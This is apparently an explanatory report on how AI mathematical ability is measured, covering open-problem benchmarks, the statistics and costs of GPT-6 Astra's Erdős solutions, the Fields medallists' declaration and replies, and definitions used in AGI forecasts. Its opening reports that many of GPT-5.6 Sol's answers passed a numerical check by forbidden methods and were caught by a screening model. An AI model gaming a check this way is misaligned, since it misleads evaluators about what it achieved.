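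A numerical match isn't a proof, and a model can also get the right digits by computing the number instead of finding a formula. A language model therefore inspects each answer for forbidden methods. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 10 of the 113 problems. Another 50 of its answers passed the numerical check but failed this inspection, so its score would otherwise have been 60. The same model at its "Max" setting had the best result in the study, solving 13 problems, of which only six had previously been unsolved. Experts have verified all six solutions.

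FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems from working mathematicians, with a checking program for each. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two because their programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect model might score only 60%. A model's failure therefore doesn't show whether the problem was too hard for it or impossible.

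Sometimes a program can only rule out wrong answers. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, present 29 open problems that ask for a simple rule to explain a pattern in the coefficients of polynomials. A model can always produce the right coefficients by assigning values arbitrarily, which explains nothing. They found no formal criterion that separates a natural rule from an arbitrary one, and even a Lean proof that the numbers always match would not show that the rule is natural. A language model therefore screens the answers that pass the program's check, and the remaining answers are only candidates until an expert reviews them. OpenAI's researchers have proposed solutions to several of the problems.

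Formal proof covers much more of mathematics. The researchers state a conjecture in Lean, and the AI has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. A false conjecture is still solvable, so the task is impossible only if the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove the conjecture. Partial progress gets no credit, however. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 families in its October release. An all-or-nothing rule would cut that release's success rate from 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems to about 6%.

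The First Proof project uses referees to assess AI-generated proofs. Its problems come from mathematicians who had solved them in their own research but had not published the solutions, so the answers were not in any training data and every problem was solvable. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and received 39 submissions. Thirty referees reviewed these double-blind, with two or three assigned to each. They judged originality, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof.

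Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution from the four systems combined, so no single system necessarily solved seven. Scientific American reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four to five right. Nature explains that only publicly available models could take part, which excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos. With ten problems, a 95% interval for the pooled success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Narrowing it would take many more problems, and referees have to grade new solutions whenever a new system appears.

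### Obscure conjectures and important ones

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested AI models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, using formal proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $50. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147, or 30%. AlphaProof Nexus, a much more elaborate system that other researchers had run on the same conjectures, solved 44. Two newer models attempted only a random sample of 100 conjectures, with $200 for each.

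FrontierMath Erdős uses nearly the same method on problems that mathematicians care about far more.

| Model | OEIS Open | FrontierMath Erdős ($300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% ($50) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% ($200, 100 conjectures) | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% ($200, 100 conjectures) | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not in the study | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not in the study | 3% |

The same model can therefore solve nearly half of one set of open problems and none of another. The OEIS conjectures were collected by asking for problems that were not famous. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and 47% concern sequences whose OEIS entries list no links or references. Many had probably stayed open because hardly anyone had worked on them. Some may also be mistranslated, which would tend to make them easier. Adamczewski did not recheck the translations but expects any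 errors to affect all models about equally.

Bloom chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős from the 652 still open in his database in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports his estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. Bloom acknowledges that his choice is subjective, and it leans towards his own interests. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

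The selection contains 65 problems, counted as 68 conjectures. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each value has its own conjecture, so a proof that the answer is 6 would also disprove the other two. A single discovery could therefore raise a model's score by more than 4 percentage points.

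Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures already contained Lean statements for 50 of the 68. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the translations. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. One of them, Problem 74, is about colouring the points of an infinite network so that linked points have different colours. In the networks it considers, two colours are enough for any finite part once a few links are removed, and the number removed can grow with the size of the part. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly that number grew. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours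 always suffice if the number grows slowly enough.

Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of n different whole numbers. Erdős asked whether the number of these primes must grow faster than log n, and Astra proved that it must. The strongest version of Astra's proof shows that the number grows at least as fast as √n.

The budgets were not quite equal in practice because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. Epoch AI charged Astra's use at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's, so Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. The correction is imperfect because Astra paced its work using a budget display that overstated how much money was left.

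### How much two solutions can show

If the 68 conjectures were a random sample from a larger pool, Astra's two solutions would give a 95% interval for its success rate of about 0.4% to 10%. A model with a true success rate of 10% would solve two or fewer of them about 3% of the time. Bloom picked the problems by hand, so the interval is only a rough guide to how Astra would do on other problems of this standard.

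The gap between Astra and any one of the other models is also too small to be convincing by itself. Suppose Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were equally good and two of their 136 attempts (68 each) succeeded by chance. Astra would have both successes with probability (68/136) × (67/135), or about 25%, and Fable would have both with the same probability. A gap of two would therefore appear about half the time, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.5 in a Fisher exact test.

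Even when all the models are included, one model solving both problems doesn't establish that it is more able than the others. If five equally able models took the test and exactly one solved each problem, the same model would solve both one time in five.

Repeated attempts provide better evidence. Epoch AI ran Astra again on the same problems, with larger budgets and different setups. Including the benchmark run, Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four, at a cost of at most $271 per success. Counting the benchmark run favours Astra, because its successes there are the reason for singling out these two problems. Without that run, Astra still succeeded in all eight attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt were below about 69%, eight successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

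The other four models each tried both problems once, and all eight attempts failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance could be as high as 31% and eight failures would still happen about 5% of the time. Astra therefore seems better than the other four as a group, at least on these two problems.

The repeats can't show how far behind any particular model is. Fable 5.1 failed its one attempt at each problem, but a model with a 50% chance of solving each would fail both a quarter of the time. Six attempts by Fable 5.1 at problem 74 would be much more informative. If all six failed, the p-value for the difference on that problem would be 0.002.

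The other four models all scored zero, so their scores also can't show which is better. GPT-5.6 Sol could be much better at mathematics than GPT-5.5 and still solve none of the 68. This is the reverse of saturation. OEIS Open is more useful for comparing models at that level because weaker models can solve some of its easier conjectures.

### What a solution costs

Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

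| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. The problem is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. The powers of 2 have this property, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

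Solving five of the 68 conjectures is useful evidence of what Astra can do with more tries, but it isn't Astra's benchmark score, because the extra attempts did not follow the protocol and the other models didn't get any. Adamczewski and Bloom report 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, two to five on each. Astra may still be able to solve some of these, since a model with a one-in-three chance on each attempt fails three times in a row about 30% of the time.

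A successful attempt can be cheap even when solutions are expensive to find, because someone also has to pay for the failures.

| Test | Cost of successful attempts | Total cost per solved conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | $10 on average | at most about $127 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, benchmark run | $218 and $247 | about $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | $47 to $1,384 | about $44,000 |

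The first total assumes that every failed attempt used its full $50. The second comes from a budget of about $20,000 for 68 attempts, and the third from the more than $220,000 that Epoch AI spent altogether. Adamczewski and Bloom consider $10,000 modest for an important open problem. The figure is very uncertain because there were only two successes, and the interval for Astra's success rate implies a range of roughly $3,000 to $80,000 per solution.

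The extra spending yielded less than the first $20,000. Astra first disproved problem 1 in the benchmark run, though over budget, so the other $200,000 or so added only problems 548 and 571, at about $100,000 each. Some of that money, however, went on solving the same problems again. OEIS Open shows similar diminishing returns on a smaller scale: each tenfold increase in spending per conjecture raised the share solved by about 10 percentage points.

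Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result in OpenAI's October release cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total is about $1,100 to $11,000 per family of results. The problems and standards of proof were different, so these estimates don't show whether OpenAI's newer model is more efficient than Astra.

### Formalisation, retired problems and the missing human score

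To score on FrontierMath Erdős, a model must find a proof and also write it in Lean, and writing it in Lean can be a far bigger task than finding it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later formal version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model that found such an argument within the $300 budget could easily run out of money before it finished formalising it, and would then score zero.

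Astra's two benchmark solutions fit this pattern. Bloom describes the arguments for both as elementary, so they needed little from outside the library. But elementary proofs may also be easier for a model to find, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations. A test that accepted ordinary proofs of the same problems could separate them, but referees would have to check the proofs.

The test also loses problems as they are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a results page that includes work by people and other AI systems, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October 2026. Many came from OpenAI's October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This 25% isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because these solvers had no $300 limit, could make more than one attempt and could get human help.

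None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had training data recent enough to include any of the solutions. Later models' training data probably will include some, and Epoch AI intends to monitor how much this matters. It notes that researchers could then compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended. If that excluded all 17 solved problems, Astra's score from the benchmark run would fall from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51, and the five original models would be tied at zero. The remaining problems would probably be harder on average, so a new model could be much better than Astra and still score zero. The excluded problems would still be useful, because a later model that fails on a problem Astra solved is probably weaker in some respect, even if it had a chance to see the answer.

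None of these tests has a proper human baseline. The one that Wang and colleagues mark on their HorizonMath chart counts only the ten calibration problems that people have already solved. For the 68 Erdős conjectures, the human score in August 2026 was zero, because Bloom included only problems that nobody had solved. Astra's 3% therefore doesn't show whether it is better or worse than mathematicians. They had solved hundreds of other Erdős problems, which were left out because they were solved, but a good mathematician given 72 hours for each of the 68 might well solve none. First Proof has the opposite bias, because the people who contributed its ten problems had solved them all. A fair comparison would need other mathematicians to attempt the same unpublished problems under the same time limit as the AI systems.

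## What a count of solved problems leaves out

FrontierMath Erdős fixes the problems, the budget and the rules in advance, but it records only whether a model settled each question. Many mathematicians care more about what people learn from the answer. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration against using open problems as a benchmark for AI.

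*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text of the statement and explains that it grew out of a week of discussions among the medallists. They had less time to consult colleagues than the organisers of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June. Even so, more than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' statement by 16 September, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

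### The medallists' argument

Solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", so mathematicians could use these problems to judge how far their understanding had come.

The declaration then explains why the sign was reliable. After someone solved a problem, other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until ideally it reached a textbook. Teachers also gave students problems to develop their skills. Solutions came slowly and passed through many people, so understanding spread along with the results.

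People can even learn from a problem they never solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with the declaration on this point. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube. He wrote down the gaps between successive cubes, then the gaps between those gaps:

| | |
|---|---|
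| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Gaps | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Gaps between the gaps | 12, 18, 24 |
| Next row | 6, 6 |

He noticed that for nth powers the rows always end in a constant, n! (1 × 2 × … × n, which is 6 for cubes). Those hours brought him no closer to proving Fermat's Last Theorem and would add nothing to a count of solved problems, but they helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later.

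The medallists next argue that AI companies break the link between solving and understanding by announcing solutions too quickly to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper has little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

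The declaration concludes that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions new ideas need to develop. This is an application of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

Goodhart's law alone doesn't show that mathematics is worse off. Suppose mathematicians used to solve ten major problems a year and absorb the ideas in all ten. AI now solves 100, and people absorb the ideas in 12. The count has risen tenfold and understanding by only a fifth, so the count is misleading, but people still understand more than before. Mathematics would be worse off only if people absorbed the ideas in fewer than ten. That could happen if students no longer had suitable problems to learn from, or if experts spent their time untangling machine proofs. The declaration gives reasons to fear this, but it says only that it "could" happen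 and offers no evidence that it has.

### Replies from mathematicians and companies

Gowers rejects the premise that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those with the opposite priority. He thinks the field has benefited from both, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He also discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models and free use of others, but has never paid him.

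Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that the standard for understanding keeps changing. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. If AI solves celebrated problems easily, he would conclude that those problems don't need exceptional human ingenuity.

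The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports part of Nguyen's case. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* explains that many published theorems hold only if the hypothesis is true. Once the proof was certified, those theorems no longer depended on an assumption, even though nobody could yet explain why the hypothesis is true. But mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was, so certification changed few minds. They had mostly hoped to learn why it was true.

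M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but criticizes his own profession. Universities have long judged mathematicians by their papers and citations, so he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what universities reward. He also thinks it naive to complain that companies have commercial aims, especially when leading mathematicians had encouraged colleagues to work with AI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao himself had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Tao has since written that the situation has become much worse.

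Doğan's point shows who could repair the measure, but it doesn't answer the complaint. If universities reward the wrong thing, producing it faster makes the problem worse. In a lecture quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), Tao proposes a change of the kind Doğan wants. He argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and finding the right proof to replace the first one. A count of digested results would track understanding much better, but it would lag years behind what AI can do.

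Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is more hopeful. Monitor.hr's *Samo da se ne preračuna* summarises his essay *The End of Mathematics*, in which he argues that the origin of a proof doesn't matter as long as people understand it. He thinks mathematicians should be delighted if AI can solve a problem for the price of a good dinner. His critic Zvonimir Šikić objects that Litt assumes the profession can adapt but doesn't show how.

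Other mathematicians share Litt's optimism. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* is based on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July. Many expected AI to help their own work, at least in the near future. Even those who thought AI might surpass them at everything objected to the idea that mathematics would then be "solved", because solving open problems is only one of the field's aims. The interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so some of them may have changed their minds, as Tao did.

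In its best-documented reply, OpenAI denied having had any access to the work that Tristan Buckmaster accused it of copying, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Even if the denial is correct, it concerns credit and doesn't address the medallists' wider objection to treating problems as a benchmark.

A group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics in the same week as the declaration, and it wants a different relationship with AI companies. Naomi Sweeting of MIT, an early signatory of the declaration, told Howlett that the current relationship is "both harmful and short-sighted". The association agrees with the medallists that mathematics is a test case for other professions.

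Some philosophers would change what counts as a solution. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. By this definition, the Riemann hypothesis would leave the list of solved problems until mathematicians can follow the argument in its 17 million lines of Lean. The definition keeps the traditional link between proof and understanding, but it makes the count depend on how quickly people understand each proof.

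### A harmful target can still measure ability

The declaration's main claim is that counting solved problems is bad for mathematics. This is separate from the claim that the count is a bad measure of what AI can do. AI proofs could deprive students of problems and leave experts with unreadable papers, and still be good evidence that AI can prove hard theorems. The medallists begin their declaration by acknowledging that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

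Goodhart's law could also make the count a worse measure of AI, because companies that compete on solved problems have a reason to favour ones that are famous, clearly stated and easy to check. The count would then measure their models' ability to solve such problems much better than their ability to do other mathematical research.

Much of what a count of solved problems leaves out is the work of choosing what to prove. Litt has pointed out that finding the right statement is often harder than proving it. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis almost in passing in a ten-page paper, and it occupied mathematicians for 167 years. The count includes Alpöge and Claude's proof but omits Riemann's contribution in posing the question.

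In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. The work also includes thinking up theorems, writing and reorganising, and AI is still bad at some of this. If AI had made proving instantaneous and changed nothing else, a 50% gain would mean that proving had taken up a third of the time. This is one person's impression, but it shows how a large gain in solving problems can become a modest gain in research.

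Such limits can disappear quickly. In January 2026 Litt judged AI to be at about the level of a contest problem, but Alberto thinks that estimate was out of date by May. By August Litt had conceded a major bet about what AI could do, according to Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*. He still thought models couldn't do certain kinds of high-quality research, but expected that to change soon.

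The same month, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI could not yet be better than all people at every aspect of mathematics, because with its speed it would already have produced far more results. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. After that release the argument no longer holds, but the manuscripts don't prove that AI has reached that level, because people had chosen the 4,000 problems for the model.

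### New ideas in AI proofs

A proof can be correct and still contain no new idea. Noahpinion describes the view that AI is strongest when it can read the whole literature and combine existing insights, and that people are still better at coming up with new ideas. To test this view, experts have to analyze the proofs and identify which ideas, if any, are new.

A count of solved problems can't show whether a step was routine or original. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced both kinds in one afternoon. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* describes how Gowers gave the model a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, and asked it to improve a bound on the size of certain sets of numbers. Rajagopal called the first improvement a routine modification of his own work. The second reduced the bound from exponential to polynomial, and he judged its key idea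 "completely original". Gowers thought the result would make a reasonable chapter in a doctoral thesis, though it relied heavily on Rajagopal's earlier ideas.

Experts have also studied the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis from OpenAI's October release. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts it with other recent AI proofs that nobody had worked through, and quotes a mathematician who calls its implications "staggering". Jonathan Keating told The Economist, whose article Hindustan Times carried, that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. This supports the view that AI is good at combining known ideas, but it also shows that this is a weak criticism, since the experts who knew those ideas hadn't combined them.

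The full Riemann hypothesis is a harder test of originality. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that mathematicians prize it partly because they are "pretty sure" that solving it requires new mathematics or a connection between previously unlinked areas. If he was right, a correct proof should contain one or the other. Keating's first impression was that the new proof looks completely different from the October one, which used familiar ideas.

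In late November, however, nobody understood the proof well enough to be sure. Alpöge warned that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and The Algorithmic Bridge says he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The search for the main idea has at least become easier, because one team has shortened the Lean code to about 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

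Reuse by other people is better evidence of an idea's value than a first impression. The disproof in the unit distance problem passes this test. Researchers adapted its method to another conjecture, and according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, Will Sawin of Princeton sharpened the result itself. The referees in First Proof's second round also judged more than correctness, but only from what was on the page, while reuse shows whether an idea works elsewhere.

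Reuse takes time to measure, and it can be unclear whose idea people are reusing. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, notes that Buckmaster gave considerable credit for his AI-assisted fluid result to ideas from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen thinks mathematicians should take communal pride in new ideas from AI, because the models learnt from their work. This reliance on earlier human work makes it harder to decide how much credit the model should get in a measure of AI ability.

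The unit distance and Rajagopal cases are enough to reject the claim that AI only solves problems by routine methods, but they don't show that AI is equally good at all research or at anything outside mathematics. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. Understanding AI considers the possibility that this ability hardly extends beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model could then prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

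### Discoveries that no proof can settle

Counting solved problems requires a list of problems and a way to recognise a solution. Some fields have no such list. In Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026), a philosopher observes that professional philosophy has no list of open questions that philosophers agree are important. In the natural sciences, researchers can often agree on the question, but they may need decades to recognise a correct answer.

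The history of astronomy shows how a count of solved problems could go wrong. Patel explains in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system but kept the orbits circular, and his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. A judge who scored the two theories by their predictions would have rejected the better idea. Johannes Kepler later noticed that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, roughly matched the gaps between the six known planets. His theory was beautiful but wrong, and the match was a coincidence. A count made at the time could have included it and left out Copernicus's insight.

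Unpublished work is an additional problem in modern biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, the system could still have counted as an open problem by the definition used for mathematics, because no published paper described it. But the model would have started from findings that few other people had. To judge what Claude added, outsiders would need complete, dated records of the group's work and its conversations with Claude, because a laboratory test could only show whether the enzymes work as claimed. The same kind of evidence would help in assessing Buckmaster's accusation against OpenAI, though in mathematics a proof checker can at least settle whether the result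 is true.

A laboratory test doesn't always settle even that. In 2023 Gerbrand Ceder's group in Berkeley, California, reported on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that uses AI to plan experiments and interpret the results. Over 17 days, it tried to make 58 materials predicted by computer calculations, and the group reported making 41 of them, all described as new. The robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns.

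The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated analysis unreliable. They also estimated that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which atoms of different elements share positions at random. The predictions had assumed a regular arrangement, which can produce much the same X-ray pattern.

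Ceder interpreted A-Lab's experiments as 41 successes, a 71% success rate, while Palgrave and Schoop interpreted the same experiments as producing no new materials. People can agree that a mathematical problem has been solved even if they dispute its importance, but they couldn't count A-Lab's successes without first agreeing on what was in the powder.

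## How these measures shape expectations

A forecast of AI progress, like a claim about present systems, needs a clear measure, because the forecaster has to know which event would count. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has found that two descriptions of nearly the same event can lead to predicted dates more than half a century apart.

### Every task or every occupation

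*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to consider what was feasible, not what would be adopted, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

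Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but the researchers' answers imply that it is later. The table shows when their combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
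| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received replies from about 10% of the recipients, and analyzed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to build its invitation list. The answers were also 21 months old on publication, and the researchers gave them before any AI system had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

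Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, participants estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category for that job was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Picturing a surgeon at work may make people think of obstacles they would overlook when reading the words "every task".

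Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the participants named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The others estimated the chance that it would be reached by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift still looks real, since even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

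To get one date from all these answers, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. These choices matter most for distant dates. People who in 2023 gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead gave no direct answer about any year after 2073, so their probabilities for the four decades up to 2116 come only from the fitted curves.

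The general forecasts also moved much more than the specific ones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the expected dates for the 32 narrower milestones in both surveys moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about AI as a whole without updating their forecasts for particular tasks to match, so the 13-year shift may partly reflect a change of mood.

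Surveys by different groups are even harder to compare. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 with an overall median of 2040. AI Impacts' 2016 survey had a median of 2061. The two surveys had different participants and wording, so the 21-year difference does not establish that experts' expectations shifted by that much.

### What would count as arrival

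Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, defines "weakly general AI" by a list of tests. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises them:

- convincing judges that it is human, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize
- scoring at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- reaching the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
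- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

In February 2026 the business-school professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had met three of the four criteria, leaving only the game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the three to different models (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), while Metaculus requires a single system to meet all four. One version of the rules also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than that. The forecast date therefore depends partly on when someone runs old tests under the right conditions, and by then an AI that has never officially qualified might be doing a week's work at a time.

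The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses a much stricter definition of AGI. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because every such occupation must meet this standard, a single one that is hard to automate could delay AGI for years.

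The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. That assumption is easy to overlook, but it affects the date by which AGI has a 50% chance overall. The conditional probability must reach 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and it would do so around 2057. This date is approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

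Strictly speaking, FRI's question is also about opinion, because panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. In 2025, FRI asked a similar question about what share of the panel would eventually describe progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 25% for rapid if she expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. Readers objected that FRI had blurred the difference between this share and a probability, and FRI revised the wording of both its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

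A third kind of definition falls between passing a list of tests and doing every occupation. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Its author bases his predicted dates for AGI partly on METR's time-horizon graph. He distinguishes these from the date when AI actually does half of those jobs, which he thinks could easily be ten years later.

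| Who forecasts | What counts as arrival | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system meets a harder set of criteria | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, newest survey | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
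| FRI's superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| FRI's experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, newest survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

The two Metaculus dates are from its question list on 26 July 2026. The dates in the table generally get later as the definitions get stricter, but the forecasters and survey dates also differ, so the table can't show how much of the spread comes from the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that different definitions lead to different forecasts.

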